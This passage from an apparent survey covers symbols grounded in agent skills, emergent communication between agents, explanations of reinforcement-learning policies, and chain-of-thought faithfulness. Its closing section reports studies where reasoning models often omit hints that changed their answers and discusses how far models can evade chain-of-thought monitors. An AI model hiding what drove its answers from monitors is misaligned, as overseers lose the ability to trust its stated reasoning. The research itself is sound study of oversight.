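Because the symbols come from the skills, changing the skills can change the symbols even if the world stays the same. Konidaris and colleagues give the example of a robot in a room. If its skills take it to the middle of each wall, it needs symbols such as "at the left wall". If they make it follow a wall until it reaches a corner or a door, it needs symbols such as "in the lower left corner". Retraining a skill can have the same effect. If the corridor robot learned to go to the lever door from everywhere, it would no longer need the symbols for the two halves of the corridor, and a planner using the old rules would reject some plans that would now work.

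The skills also limit which goals the agent can plan for. A robot whose skills always end at a door or at the charger can't make a plan that is certain to finish in cell 5. Konidaris and colleagues recommend skills shaped like funnels, which start from many states and end in few, because these are easiest to chain together.

The planner can easily handle new goals that the same skills can reach, because it can reuse everything it has learned. It has more trouble with new objects. With the original method, a robot in an office would have to learn separately about picking up each object in each location. SkillWrapper and UniPred instead learn rules with variables, such as "pick up any object with nothing on top". The one-armed robot learned its rules in three small scenes and then used them in a larger scene that contained all the objects. UniPred learned to clear a table with two toys and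 could then clear one with three.

Rules with variables still depend on recognising the new objects. When Yang and colleagues replaced the objects on the one-armed robot's table with different ones, GPT-5's accuracy in judging whether something was stacked on the plate fell from 100% to 73%. They note that a plate that is too small may look like a saucer, so the rules for plates no longer seem to apply.

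## How do agents come to share symbols, and how can one tell that they do?

A robot can plan with symbols that no other robot understands. To coordinate with a second robot, it seems to need shared interpretation, meaning that both connect the same signal with the same situations and actions. Agents rewarded for coordinating can develop signals without human help, but their success does not show that they interpret those signals the same way. Two agents can succeed every time while interpreting each signal in opposite ways, and an agent can send informative messages that its partner ignores.

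### Signalling games and naming games

The philosopher David Lewis described the signalling game in *Convention* (1969). A sender sees which state the world is in and chooses a signal, which has no meaning at first. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an action. Each state has one right action, and both players gain if the receiver takes it.

Suppose one corridor robot can see whether the charger is free, and a second robot has to decide whether to come back or keep working. The first can beep once or twice. One beep could mean "free" and two "in use", or the reverse. Either convention works perfectly if both robots follow it. Lewis called such conventions signalling systems. The robots can also get stuck without one. If the first always beeps once, the second learns nothing from the beep and does whatever is best on average, and neither can do better by changing its behaviour alone.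 With more than two states, some signals may distinguish states while others stand for several.

The naming game, which Luc Steels introduced in 1995, shows how a population can settle on a vocabulary. Two agents, a speaker and a hearer, look at the same objects. The speaker picks one and says a word for it, inventing a word if it has none, and the hearer guesses which object the speaker means. If the guess is right, both strengthen their link between the word and the object. If it is wrong, the speaker points to the object and the hearer learns the word. After many such exchanges between pairs of agents, the whole population uses the same word for each object.

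In Steels's Talking Heads experiment, robots that were free to interact developed a language that bore little resemblance to natural language, according to *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* (2016).

### Learning signals from a shared reward

In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) had two neural networks, a sender and a receiver, play a signalling game with photographs. Both see the same two photographs. The sender is told which one is the target and sends a single symbol from a fixed vocabulary. The receiver sees the photographs in random order and uses the symbol to choose one. If it chooses the target, both agents earn a reward of 1.

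At first the symbols are random and the receiver guesses. After a success, training makes both agents' choices more likely in similar situations, so a chance match between a symbol and a picture can become a convention. This works well only if the agents share the reward. *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games* (2019) reports that, in a game where two agents exchange several messages before answering, they succeeded much more often when each agent's reward also included its partner's.

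### New words for frequent instructions

The vocabulary in these games usually has a fixed size, whereas people coin words for things they often need to say. Jergéus, Karlsson Oinonen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning Abstractions via Reinforcement Learning*, gave an artificial agent this ability. An architect sees a target shape on a six-by-six grid and tells a builder where to place blocks. The architect starts with 12 messages, one for each of the six positions where a vertical block can go and the six where a horizontal block can go.

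The architect alternates between learning and inventing words:

1. It practises with its current messages, using reinforcement learning to estimate the return from sending each one.
2. It searches its past messages for sequences that recur, scores them by length and frequency, and turns the best one into a new word.
3. It replays its stored experience with the new word in place of the sequence, so that it has an estimate of the word's value before it resumes practice.

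Each additional message multiplies the reward by 0.9, so finishing a shape two messages sooner makes the final bonus about 23% larger. This gives the architect a reason to use the new words.

The shapes were L's, C's and upside-down U's in various positions. The architect needed 350,000 rounds of training to learn to build them all without new words, and 160,000 when it could invent words. When Jergéus and colleagues supplied suitable words from the start, it needed only 17,500, so most of the 160,000 rounds evidently went on finding the words. The architect invented a word for the upside-down U early on and one for the C near the end, but none for the L.

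Such a word stands for a sequence of actions, much as a planner's symbol stands for a skill. However, the experiment assumes that the builder understands every message perfectly, including new ones. The results therefore show that a richer vocabulary can help the speaker learn, but not how a listener would find out what a new word means.

### Accepting a word only if it fits

A shared reward requires someone to score the agents' joint performance. In the Metropolis–Hastings naming game, named after a method of statistical sampling, agents instead judge each other's words by their own observations. Two agents attend to the same thing, and each has its own word for it. The speaker proposes its word, and the listener accepts with probability

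r = min(1, P(z | speaker's word) / P(z | listener's word)),

where z is the listener's internal representation of what it observes. P(z | word) says how well z fits the listener's own idea of things with that name.

Suppose the listener calls something "k3" and the speaker proposes "k7". If the observation fits the listener's category for k7 better than its category for k3, the listener always accepts the proposal. If it fits k7 half as well, the listener accepts half the time. The listener then updates its categories using whichever word it kept, and the two agents swap roles. Neither agent can observe the other's internal state or is told whether its word was right.

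*Decentralized Collective World Model for Emergent Communication and Coordination* (Nomura, Aoki and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to two agents that draw a shape together. Each agent compares its own recent messages with its partner's and acts on whichever set better explains its observations. When the agents could perceive different things, they coordinated better with communication than without it, although a centralised system did better still.

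### The same words for different experiences

*Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding* (Zhang, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) uses the naming game to study how two agents might come to share words for emotions. One agent's inputs came from videos of male actors expressing eight emotions, and the other's came from videos of female actors doing the same. Each agent received facial movements, the sound of the voice and a simulated bodily signal for how pleasant and arousing the experience was.

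| Measure | No communication | Listener judges each word | Listener accepts every word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on words (kappa) | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Match between agent A's categories and the actors' emotions | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| The same for agent B | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Similarity of inner representations | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance. It is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. If the agents used eight words equally often, a kappa of 0.51 would mean they chose the same word about 57% of the time.

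The starting value of 0.01 is weak evidence that the agents' categories differed. Agents that never communicate number their categories independently, so their words would match only by chance even if their categories were identical. Part of the rise therefore comes from the agents agreeing on names. But the match with the actors' emotions does not depend on names, and it rose too, so communication also changed which experiences the agents grouped together.

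It did not make their internal representations significantly more similar. Zhang and colleagues find this unsurprising because a single word carries far less information than the experience it names.

Agreement also persisted when the agents' simulated bodies differed. When happy events produced an unpleasant bodily signal in agent B, kappa was still 0.49. When B was less sensitive to arousal, kappa was 0.39, and communication helped B most with anger and fear, both high-arousal emotions.

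One reason for caution is that the researchers generated the bodily signals from the emotion each actor was told to express, so the inputs already strongly hinted at the intended categories. Without these signals, kappa reached only 0.38, compared with 0.34 for accepting every word.

### Agents that see differently

*Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning* (Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi, 2026) tested what happens when agents have different visual systems. The agents exchanged five-token descriptions of photographs and accepted or rejected them as in the naming game. Agent A always used the same visual network, while agent B used one of three. All the networks stayed fixed during the experiment.

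| Agent B's visual network | Similarity of the two visual systems | Similarity of the agents' messages | Partner's message identifies the right photograph out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as A's | 1.00 | 0.94 | 75.5% |
| Smaller version of A's | 0.42 | 0.87 | 62.0% |
| Trained by a different method | 0.07 | 0.67 | 35.5% |

Similarity here means that the same pairs of photographs look alike to both agents, or receive similar messages from both. As the visual systems diverged, the messages became less useful, but even the worst result was well above the 10% expected by chance.

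A shared language can also fit one agent's way of seeing better than the other's. In the most different pair, each agent was given a photograph and ten of its partner's messages. Agent A picked the right message 70.3% of the time and agent B 47.7%. These figures come from only three runs for each pairing, and they varied considerably.

High agreement can also be worthless, because agents agree easily when they use the same few messages for everything. With the smaller version of A's network, agents that accepted every proposal still produced similar messages, with a score of 0.77. But they used an average of 3.5 different messages for 5,000 photographs, compared with 90.8 when they judged each proposal, and a partner's message identified the right photograph only 15.8% of the time.

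Agents may also agree with little help from communication. In *Lexical Consensus*, Vera (2026) taught several agents nonsense words, such as "slithy", for categories of pictures. Each agent learned from different examples, but all had the same visual network. Without any contact, they all agreed on 93% of new pictures. Feedback from one another raised this to 98% but hardly changed their internal representations. An experiment on communication therefore needs a comparison group of agents that cannot communicate.

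### Agreement on something unintended

*How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) found the opposite combination. In its repeat of the photograph game of Lazaridou and colleagues, the agents' representations matched each other closely but not the concepts in the pictures.

They measured how similar each pair of pictures was in the sender's representations, in the receiver's, and in the original visual input, then correlated the three sets of similarities. After successful training, the sender's and receiver's similarities had a correlation of 0.98 with each other, but each had a correlation of only 0.33 with the input's. Two pictures of avocados that were similar in the input became dissimilar in both agents' representations, while pictures of a cabin in a field and a telephone became almost identical.

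Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the pictures with random noise. The agents still picked the target 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The noise contained no objects, so the agents could hardly have been naming them. When the researchers made the other image in a pair the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of pairs. This suggests that a symbol meant something like "the one with more of this property" rather than the name of an object, such as "beaver".

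When the agents see different photographs of the same two concepts, they can no longer compare the details of a single picture, which should encourage them to use the concepts. Agents trained this way still scored 87% on noise. However, they also scored 83% on new pairs of different photographs, so their symbols must have depended on something that pictures of the same concept tend to share, even if it was only a texture or a colour.

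### Messages that nobody uses

Researchers often interpret agents' messages by checking what the messages correlate with. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) automates this. Its algorithm groups messages by a property of the image, such as the shape it contains, and looks for positions where the word is the same within a group but differs between groups. Such a pattern can show what a message is about, but not whether the receiver uses it.

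Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, call these two things positive signalling and positive listening. An agent signals if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does, and listens if the messages it receives change its behaviour. The researchers found a case where agents signalled even though none listened.

Two agents played a game in which each chose an action and their rewards depended on both choices. Both could see the table of rewards, which changed every round, and they exchanged messages before acting. The researchers measured how much information an agent's message gave about its own next action, with 0 meaning none. They repeated the experiment with each message replaced by a random one before it reached the partner.

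| Version | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal messages | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| No training of messages | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The messages were about as informative when no agent could receive them as when one could. This happened because the network produced both actions and messages from the same internal layers, which learned to separate situations according to the best action. Even an untrained output attached to those layers tends to give different messages for different actions. The effect almost disappeared when separate networks produced the actions and messages.

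The partner had little reason to listen, because the reward table already gave it the same information about what the other agent would do. Changing the message made almost no difference to the partner's choice in 89% of the games with two actions and 99.9% of those with eight.

Correlating messages with the partner's actions can also miss communication that is taking place. Suppose one agent always announces its move truthfully, and the other uses the announcement to choose the best reply. The best reply depends on that round's rewards, so the same announcement leads to different actions in different rounds, and the average correlation may be zero. Lowe and colleagues therefore propose measuring the causal influence of communication by keeping the situation fixed, changing only the message, and recording how the probabilities of the partner's actions change.

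### Successful misunderstandings

Agents can pass even this test without a shared interpretation. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can happen in a version of Lewis's game where the sender and receiver are in separate rooms.

The sender sees a red or green light and sends a signal. The receiver, which cannot see the light, opens or closes a switch that the sender cannot see. Both then receive the same reward, +1 or −1. In one version, opening is right for red and closing is right for green. The agents don't know this rule. They take turns as sender and receiver, and each keeps separate scores for the signals it sends and the signals it receives, adding the reward after every round.

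Call the agents A and B and the signals "ba" and "du". They may end up with these habits:

| Sender | Light | Signal | Receiver's action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Red | ba | B opens the switch | +1 |
| A | Green | du | B closes the switch | +1 |
| B | Red | du | A opens the switch | +1 |
| B | Green | ba | A closes the switch | +1 |

Agents A and B succeed in every round, but A says "ba" for red and B says it for green. B opens the switch when it hears "ba", and A closes it. Each signal changes what the receiver does, so the agents are listening to each other.

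A can learn a false rule if it assumes that B interprets signals as A does. For example, A says "ba" when the light is red and earns a reward. Since A would have closed the switch on hearing "ba", it wrongly concludes that closing is right for red. B would make the same mistake, so the two could agree on the opposite of the correct rule.

Kondylidis and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times. After 10,000 rounds, they introduced a new agent or let two existing agents interact for the first time, then continued for another 10,000 rounds. Alignment measures how similarly the agents interpret signals.

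| Agents at first | Reward | Alignment | Change | Final reward | Final alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.00 | 0.48 | A third agent joins | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Three, all interacting | 0.99 | 0.98 | A fourth agent joins | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Three, two of whom never interact | 0.99 | 0.68 | Those two start interacting | 0.71 | 0.76 |

In about 40% of runs, the receiver almost always took the action the sender intended, and in another 40% it almost never did, so the alignment of 0.48 does not describe a typical pair.

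Let s(X) be the signal agent X sends for red, and r(X) the signal X responds to with the right action for red. A can inform B if s(A) = r(B), and B can inform A if s(B) = r(A). Neither equation constrains the other, so the agents settle on "ba" or "du" independently for each direction, and the two choices differ half the time.

If a third agent, C, has to understand both A and B, then s(A) = r(C) = s(B). The same argument applied to A and B shows that all six values are equal, so all three agents must use the signals in the same way.

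If A and B never interact, this argument breaks down. They must still send the same signals as each other, because C has to understand both, and they must respond to signals in the same way, because both have to understand C. But the signal they send for red can differ from the one they respond to as red. In that case A and B have identical habits and still cannot communicate. (The semantic distance between rule sets, described earlier, would be zero for these two agents.)

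The figures fit this account. In a run that ends this way, two of the three pairs always succeed and the third always fails once it starts interacting, so the average reward is 1/3. If half the runs end this way and the average reward is 1 in the others, the overall average is 2/3, close to the 0.71 observed.

### How far a two-state game reaches

This game is enough to show that agents can coordinate without shared interpretation, but not how often they do so elsewhere. A perfect match between two agents should be rarer with more states. With n states and n signals, there are n! ways to pair them, so two independently learned conventions match completely with probability 1/n!, which is 1/2 for two states and 1/6 for three. Kondylidis and colleagues also tried three states and a version with unequal rewards, and again found that having three agents all interact was enough to produce shared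 interpretations.

The same problem occurs in neural agents with a more complicated task. *From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of agents to find and pick up the more valuable of two items on a grid. Each agent saw the value of only one item, and the agents could not see each other. Training partners succeeded 98.7% of the time, but an agent paired with a copy of itself succeeded only 6.5% of the time. It understood its partner's messages but not its own. Training three agents instead of two raised success with a copy to 94.4%. With only two agents, letting each also practise with a copy of itself raised it to 96.8%.

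However, the argument that three agents are enough assumes they use the same few signals. With a large vocabulary, each agent could use its own private words, which the others would learn to understand but it would never need to understand itself. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues mention earlier work in which larger populations had less similar languages because listeners adapted to each speaker separately. The agents in the two-state game forget words they have not used recently, which helps keep the vocabulary small.

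The separate rooms also help hide the mismatch. If the sender could see what the receiver did, or if both knew the right action for each light, the mismatch would be easy to detect. In the naming game, pointing exposes such mismatches. Kondylidis and colleagues chose separate rooms as an extreme model of agents that perceive the world very differently, such as people and machines. People working with a robot can usually see at least some of what it does, so the experiment probably overstates how long such a misunderstanding would last.

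How hard misunderstandings are to repair may also depend on the learning rule. The agents add up all their past rewards and stop random exploration after 5,000 rounds, so a habit that has succeeded thousands of times is hard to change. Agents that gave more weight to recent rewards might recover after a newcomer arrives, though at least one of the original pair would still have to change its habits.

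### New partners, swapped roles and changed messages

These experiments support three checks on agents that seem to share symbols. One is to introduce a new agent and see whether it can learn to work with every member of the group. The newcomer should have time to learn, since an agent trained elsewhere may fail only because it learned a different convention. In the two-state game, a newcomer could learn to work with all the original agents if they shared an interpretation, but not if they had opposite interpretations and kept them.

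Swapping roles takes less computation, since an agent can be tested with a copy of itself and needs no further training. If it cannot act correctly on its own messages, it uses signals differently when sending and receiving. The test works only for agents that have learned both roles, so it cannot be used in the photograph game, where one network always sends and the other always receives.

The third check is to replace a message with another one the sender actually uses, while keeping everything else the same. Lowe and colleagues warn against switching the channel off instead, because a neural network may fail on unfamiliar input even if the messages contained nothing useful.

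| Problem | New partner that can learn | Swapped roles | Changed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The receiver ignores the messages | May miss it | May miss it | Detects it |
| Two agents read the signals in opposite ways | Detects it | Detects it | Misses it |
| The agents agree on an unintended concept | May miss it | May miss it | Misses it |

Detecting the last problem requires changing what the agents observe. Bouchacourt and Baroni exposed it by replacing the pictures with noise. For the corridor robots, one could test whether a signal means "the charger is in use" by putting a box at the charger instead of a robot. If the sender gives the same signal, it may mean only "something is in the way", even if both robots have always acted on it correctly.

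## Do symbolic descriptions help people understand an agent?

Symbolic descriptions can help people understand an agent, but people are poor judges of which descriptions help. In one study, participants strongly preferred written summaries that did not make them better at recognising the agent. In another, participants predicted an agent's next move better with one kind of explanation than with another, but did not prefer it. People can also learn about the agent's task from an explanation without learning how the agent behaves.

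### Answering "why not?" in the user's words

People often want an explanation because an agent did something unexpected, so they ask why it did that instead of something else. Kambhampati and colleagues argued that the answer should use the person's own vocabulary. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) shows how a system can produce such answers.

One example comes from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the agent has to jump over a skull to reach a key. If a user asks why the agent doesn't just walk left, the system answers that moving left fails here because it requires the left to be clear of skulls.

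The system needs a classifier for each concept it uses, such as "skull on the left". Sreedharan and colleagues chose the concepts for Montezuma's Revenge themselves. For two versions of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, they asked 13 students to play and describe the concepts that seemed relevant. The classifiers were over 99% accurate on average.

The system tries out the user's plan in the agent's model of the task, which can be a simulator, and finds the first action that fails. It then looks for a missing precondition:

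1. List every concept that is absent from the state where the action failed. The opposite of each concept also counts as a concept, so "no skull on the left" can be on the list.
2. Sample other states near the two plans by taking random walks from them.
3. Whenever the action works in a state where a listed concept is absent, cross that concept off, because the action evidently doesn't require it.
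4. Give the user a concept that remains. If none remains, report that the vocabulary is incomplete.

If the user's plan works but costs more than the agent's, the system looks for concepts that raise the cost of actions in the user's plan. In a version of the game where the agent can also attack the skull, the system's explanation is that attacking when a skull is on the left costs at least 500. The agent's whole plan costs 20.

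### How confident is the answer?

An irrelevant concept can stay on the list by chance, especially if it is nearly always present. Suppose a concept is present in a share q of all states. If the action requires it, it will be present every time the action works. If the action doesn't, it will still be present in n successful cases in a row with probability qⁿ. Starting from even odds and assuming perfect classifiers, the probability that it is a precondition is

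1 / (1 + qⁿ).

After ten successful cases, this is 99.9% for a concept present in half of all states but only 52.5% for one present in 99% of them.

Sreedharan and colleagues use a calculation of this kind that also allows for classifier errors, and they drop a concept once its probability falls below 1%. Their system found the right precondition in every test, but in one case its confidence was only 0.511 because the concept was so common. It had eliminated all the other candidates after about 100 samples, which would have been enough to identify the precondition if the vocabulary had been known to be complete.

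The calculation assumes that an irrelevant concept is no more common in states where the action works than in other states. If a light comes on whenever the corridor robot's charger is free, "the light is on" could look like a precondition for charging.

Even a correct answer of this kind describes the task, not the policy. It gives a reason to jump but doesn't show how the network selected that action. Walking into the skull fails for every agent, so the same answer would apply to two agents with quite different networks.

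### Graphs of a whole policy

*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) summarises what an agent does over time in an abstract policy graph. Each node is a group of states that the agent treats alike, with the action it takes there. Arrows show which groups the agent may reach next and how likely each one is. In the corridor robot's graph, a person could start at "far from the charger with a low battery" and follow the arrows to see that the robot will travel home, charge and go back to work.

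The method first groups recorded states by the agent's action. Within each group, it measures the importance of every true-or-false feature as

(V₀ − V₁) √(p₀p₁),

where V₀ and V₁ are the average expected returns of states in which the feature is false and true, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of such states. It repeatedly splits a group on the feature with the largest importance, ignoring the sign, until no feature matters much. It then counts how often the agent moves from one group to another. The features used for the splits also help to explain single decisions, since they are the ones that determine which group a state belongs to.

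Topin and Veloso tested this on a simulated workshop, where an agent makes items out of other items. With 15 items, the workshop has 32,768 states. Using a tenth of the states in which the task was unfinished, the method was over 93% accurate at identifying whether a feature mattered. It also predicted the agent's future actions perfectly when the workshop was deterministic. When there was randomness, predictions further ahead were less accurate. The graphs stayed small even when the workshop had over a billion states.

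Grouping states by expected return can hide differences, because two states may be equally good but lead to different behaviour later. People also may not understand a graph even if it is small. Topin and Veloso were still running a user study when they published.

More recently, *SIA* (Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) used graphs to examine agents that control mobile networks. It extends *SYMBXRL* (Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues, 2025) with symbols for forecasts, such as "throughput has risen to a high level but will probably drop". In its policy graphs, the nodes are actions, and labels show how often the agent takes each action and the average reward.

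One agent divides an antenna's capacity among groups of users. Its most common action, giving everything to the group with the best signal, earned an average reward of 0.73, while giving that group 85% earned 0.80. This surprised the researchers, because serving several groups at once should cause interference. They traced the problem to the reward, which partly depends on how evenly the users have received data since the start. Once the totals are large, a single decision barely affects this part of the reward, so this part gives the agent little guidance. The two averages alone don't prove this, because they come from different situations, and more than one group was present in only 17% of steps. The researchers learned where to look from the graph, but they needed the reward formula to find the flaw.

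Another agent chose the quality of a video stream. It received eight bandwidth values (three past, one current and four forecast) and eight throughput values (seven past and one current). Its choices were most strongly related to the throughput from two steps earlier, not the latest value. Jabbari and colleagues think the agent had learned from the bandwidth forecasts to focus on values near, but not at, the end of a list.

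The researchers gave the related inputs the same layout and trained a new agent. Its average bitrate was 9% higher than that of an agent without forecasts, while the agent with mismatched inputs had a bitrate 1.8% higher. But the new agent also received forecasts of throughput and delay, from a different forecasting model, so the layout may not explain the whole gain.

### Explanations written by language models

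Engineers can work with such graphs, but other people may find symbolic descriptions, such as large decision trees, hard to read. Language models can turn symbols into ordinary sentences, but they may add false claims about the agent.

In *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) train Atari agents that choose actions using equations over the coordinates of objects on the screen. They give GPT-4 the equations and the meaning of each variable. When they simply asked for an explanation, GPT-4 gave empty answers, such as "the policy is complex", so they had it work through the equations step by step. To explain a single decision, they also give it the coordinates and how sensitive the agent's choice is to each one.

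This was useful in Pong, where it revealed that the decision depended more on the opponent's paddle than on the ball, the same shortcut that Delfosse and colleagues found with concept bottlenecks. But GPT-4 also got the movement of the agent's own paddle wrong. Someone who can read the equations could catch some of these errors, but the explanations are meant for people who can't. Luo and colleagues give examples of the explanations but leave measuring their quality to future work.

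Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, start from an agent's recorded behaviour. They use DAgger to copy the policy into a decision tree and find the path through the tree that leads to the action they want to explain. A language model then receives the tests on this path and uses them to explain the action.

Their main example is a search-and-rescue game, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Some agents clear rubble as soon as they find it, while others explore every room first. In some situations, both strategies lead to the same next move. The table shows how often GPT-4 identified the right strategy in these situations. Each figure is based on 20 explanations.

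| What GPT-4 received about the agent's behaviour | Agent that clears rubble first | Agent that explores first |
|---|---|---|
| Path through the decision tree | 90% | 90% |
| Recorded states and actions | 60% | 0% |
| Nothing | 70% | 0% |

Without the tree, GPT-4 assumed that a rescuer would start rescuing, so it did fairly well when the agent did so and failed completely otherwise. The tree path corrected this assumption because it tested for unexplored rooms but not for rubble. However, these agents followed strategies the researchers had written by hand, which are probably easier to copy into a tree than a neural network's policy.

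A third approach summarises an agent's overall behaviour without building a tree or other surrogate. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) translates recorded observations and actions into text and has a language model describe the patterns. It generates ten summaries and uses their distances from the average to choose one that is neither too general nor too specific. A later version, described in *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), can handle longer recordings by summarising them in parts and then summarising the summaries.

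Experts who had watched two-minute videos of the agents judged about 84% of the points in the summaries to be correct, counting partial matches as half. A video can show whether an agent avoids lava, but not what it pays attention to. For example, all the experts rejected a claim that one agent "frequently checks for walls", but neither they nor the language model could see what the agent was checking.

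### What people preferred and what they could do

Three of these projects tested their explanations on people, and each measured both preference and performance.

| Study | What people preferred | What people could do |
|---|---|---|
| Sreedharan and colleagues | A missing precondition, over being told only which action failed (19 of 20 choices) | Solve a puzzle in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 for people shown highlighted images |
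| Zhang and colleagues | No clear preference between explanations based on the tree path and on recorded actions | Predict the agent's next move more accurately with the tree path |
| Admoni and colleagues | Written summaries, over video highlights (75.5% of participants) | Recognise the agent about equally well with either |

In Sreedharan and colleagues' study, people played a version of Sokoban in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing a box. Players who pushed the box too early saw either the missing precondition or an image that highlighted important areas, including the switch, and then had to start again. Telling players that the switch must be on nearly gives away the solution, so it is not surprising that it helped. The result shows that people understood the game better, but they did not have to predict what an agent would do.

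Zhang and colleagues tested this with 29 participants, who watched part of an agent's route, predicted its next move, read an explanation and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times higher with a tree-path explanation than with none, and 14 times higher than with an explanation based on recorded actions. The tree-path explanations did not differ significantly from those written by a human expert.

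Participants also saw the tests from the tree path in a plain, fixed format. The odds of a correct prediction were 18 times higher with the language model's version of the same tests, so the wording mattered as well as the symbols. Together, these ratios suggest that people can predict less accurately with a poor explanation than with none.

Participants preferred the language model's version to the plain one, and the expert's explanations to the language model's. But they rated explanations based on recorded actions about as highly as those based on the tree. In interviews, some said they noticed that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but still liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of another agent.

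Zhang and colleagues also conclude that people cannot reliably detect false statements in explanations, but it would take a larger study to show this. They found no significant link between the statements participants marked as false and the ones that were false. Their estimate was so imprecise that it is also compatible with people being quite good at detecting them.

The 192 participants in Admoni and colleagues' study had to match a summary, either written or made of video highlights, to one of three short videos. The agents in the videos had to find a key and unlock a door. One agent had a wide view, one could see only nearby squares and one moved at random. Participants did better than chance with both kinds of summary, and the differences between the two were not significant for any agent. For the agent that could see only nearby squares, people who read the text were more confident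 but not significantly more accurate.

Some participants liked the text because it gave reasons. One said the agent seemed to turn at random in the video, but "the summary explains why." The language model had only the agent's observations, actions and rewards as input, so the reasons it gave for the agent's behavior were guesses. Neither the preference ratings nor the matching task tested whether those guesses were correct.

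### Predicting what the agent will do

Predicting an agent's behaviour in new situations is a stricter test, because the explanation has to be right about that particular agent. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) use this test in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, with a benchmark based on Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. They trained three policies with different rewards: one seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. The benchmark has 41 questions about these policies, such as why an agent made a pickaxe instead of a sword.

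To score an explanation, a language model reads it and writes five predictions. Each one specifies a change to the situation and the action the agent should then take if the explanation is right. The researchers make each change, run the policy and count how many predictions match the agent's actions.

Suppose someone is told that the agent made a stone pickaxe because it wanted to mine iron. This reason makes sense in Crafter and could be given for any of the three policies. If the agent still makes the pickaxe after the iron is gone, the explanation was probably wrong for this agent. Someone relying only on general knowledge of the game would predict the same action for all three policies, so at least one prediction must be wrong whenever the policies act differently.

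Familiar tasks make this error harder to detect. Kim and colleagues also tested explanations of classifiers for diabetes, credit risk and reoffending, where guessing would score 0.50. A language model scored 0.74 without using the classifiers, higher than every method that used them. Prior knowledge of the subjects was enough for it to predict the classifiers' answers.

Kim and colleagues' own method, FAX, checks an explanation before anyone reads it. It splits a draft into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones by editing the situation or searching for a change that would alter the agent's action. It keeps claims that pass, removes or rewrites those that fail, and omits or hedges those it cannot settle. The results on Crafter were:

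| How the explanation was produced | Correct predictions | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output from explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools, no checking | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| The same, after reconsidering its draft | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| The same, after testing its claims (FAX) | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

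A language model rated the explanations highly for informativeness and fluency, even though their predictions were wrong more than four times out of five. Asking the model to reconsider its draft barely helped. Testing the claims against the policy raised the score to 0.46, with the largest gain on "why" questions, from 0.13 to 0.54.

The comparison may favour FAX, because the scoring model sets different tests for each explanation. If FAX finds that the agent still makes a pickaxe without iron, it can include this in the explanation, and the scoring model may then set almost the same test. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that simple, directly tested claims may score higher, and suggest also testing all explanations on a fixed set of situations. They did not test whether FAX helps people make better predictions, and even its explanations led to more wrong predictions than right ones.

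## Can the words of a language-model agent serve as its symbols?

The language models in the last section explained the behaviour of other agents. When a language model is the agent, it writes about its own decisions, usually before making them. Suppose one controls the corridor robot. At cell 8 with a charge of 0.42, it might write that the trip home uses 0.40, that it should keep 0.10 in reserve and that it should therefore turn back. This text, called a chain of thought, is already in words people can read, so nobody has to choose predicates or fit a tree. But the network that writes it is as subsymbolic as any other, and the words may not describe how it decides.

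The text is also part of the process that produces the model's answer. A language model makes one pass through its layers for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. Everything written so far is input to the next pass, so the model can use the text as working memory, as a person uses paper for a long multiplication. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) argues that this limits how much a model can hide. The text may be a justification added afterwards if the model can settle an answer in a single pass, but otherwise the model has to write down some of its working.

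### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test whether a chain of thought is faithful by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

In their 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion and an answer left in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Rewarding a model for correct answers made it more open about using hints, but *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) notes that this improvement soon levelled off.

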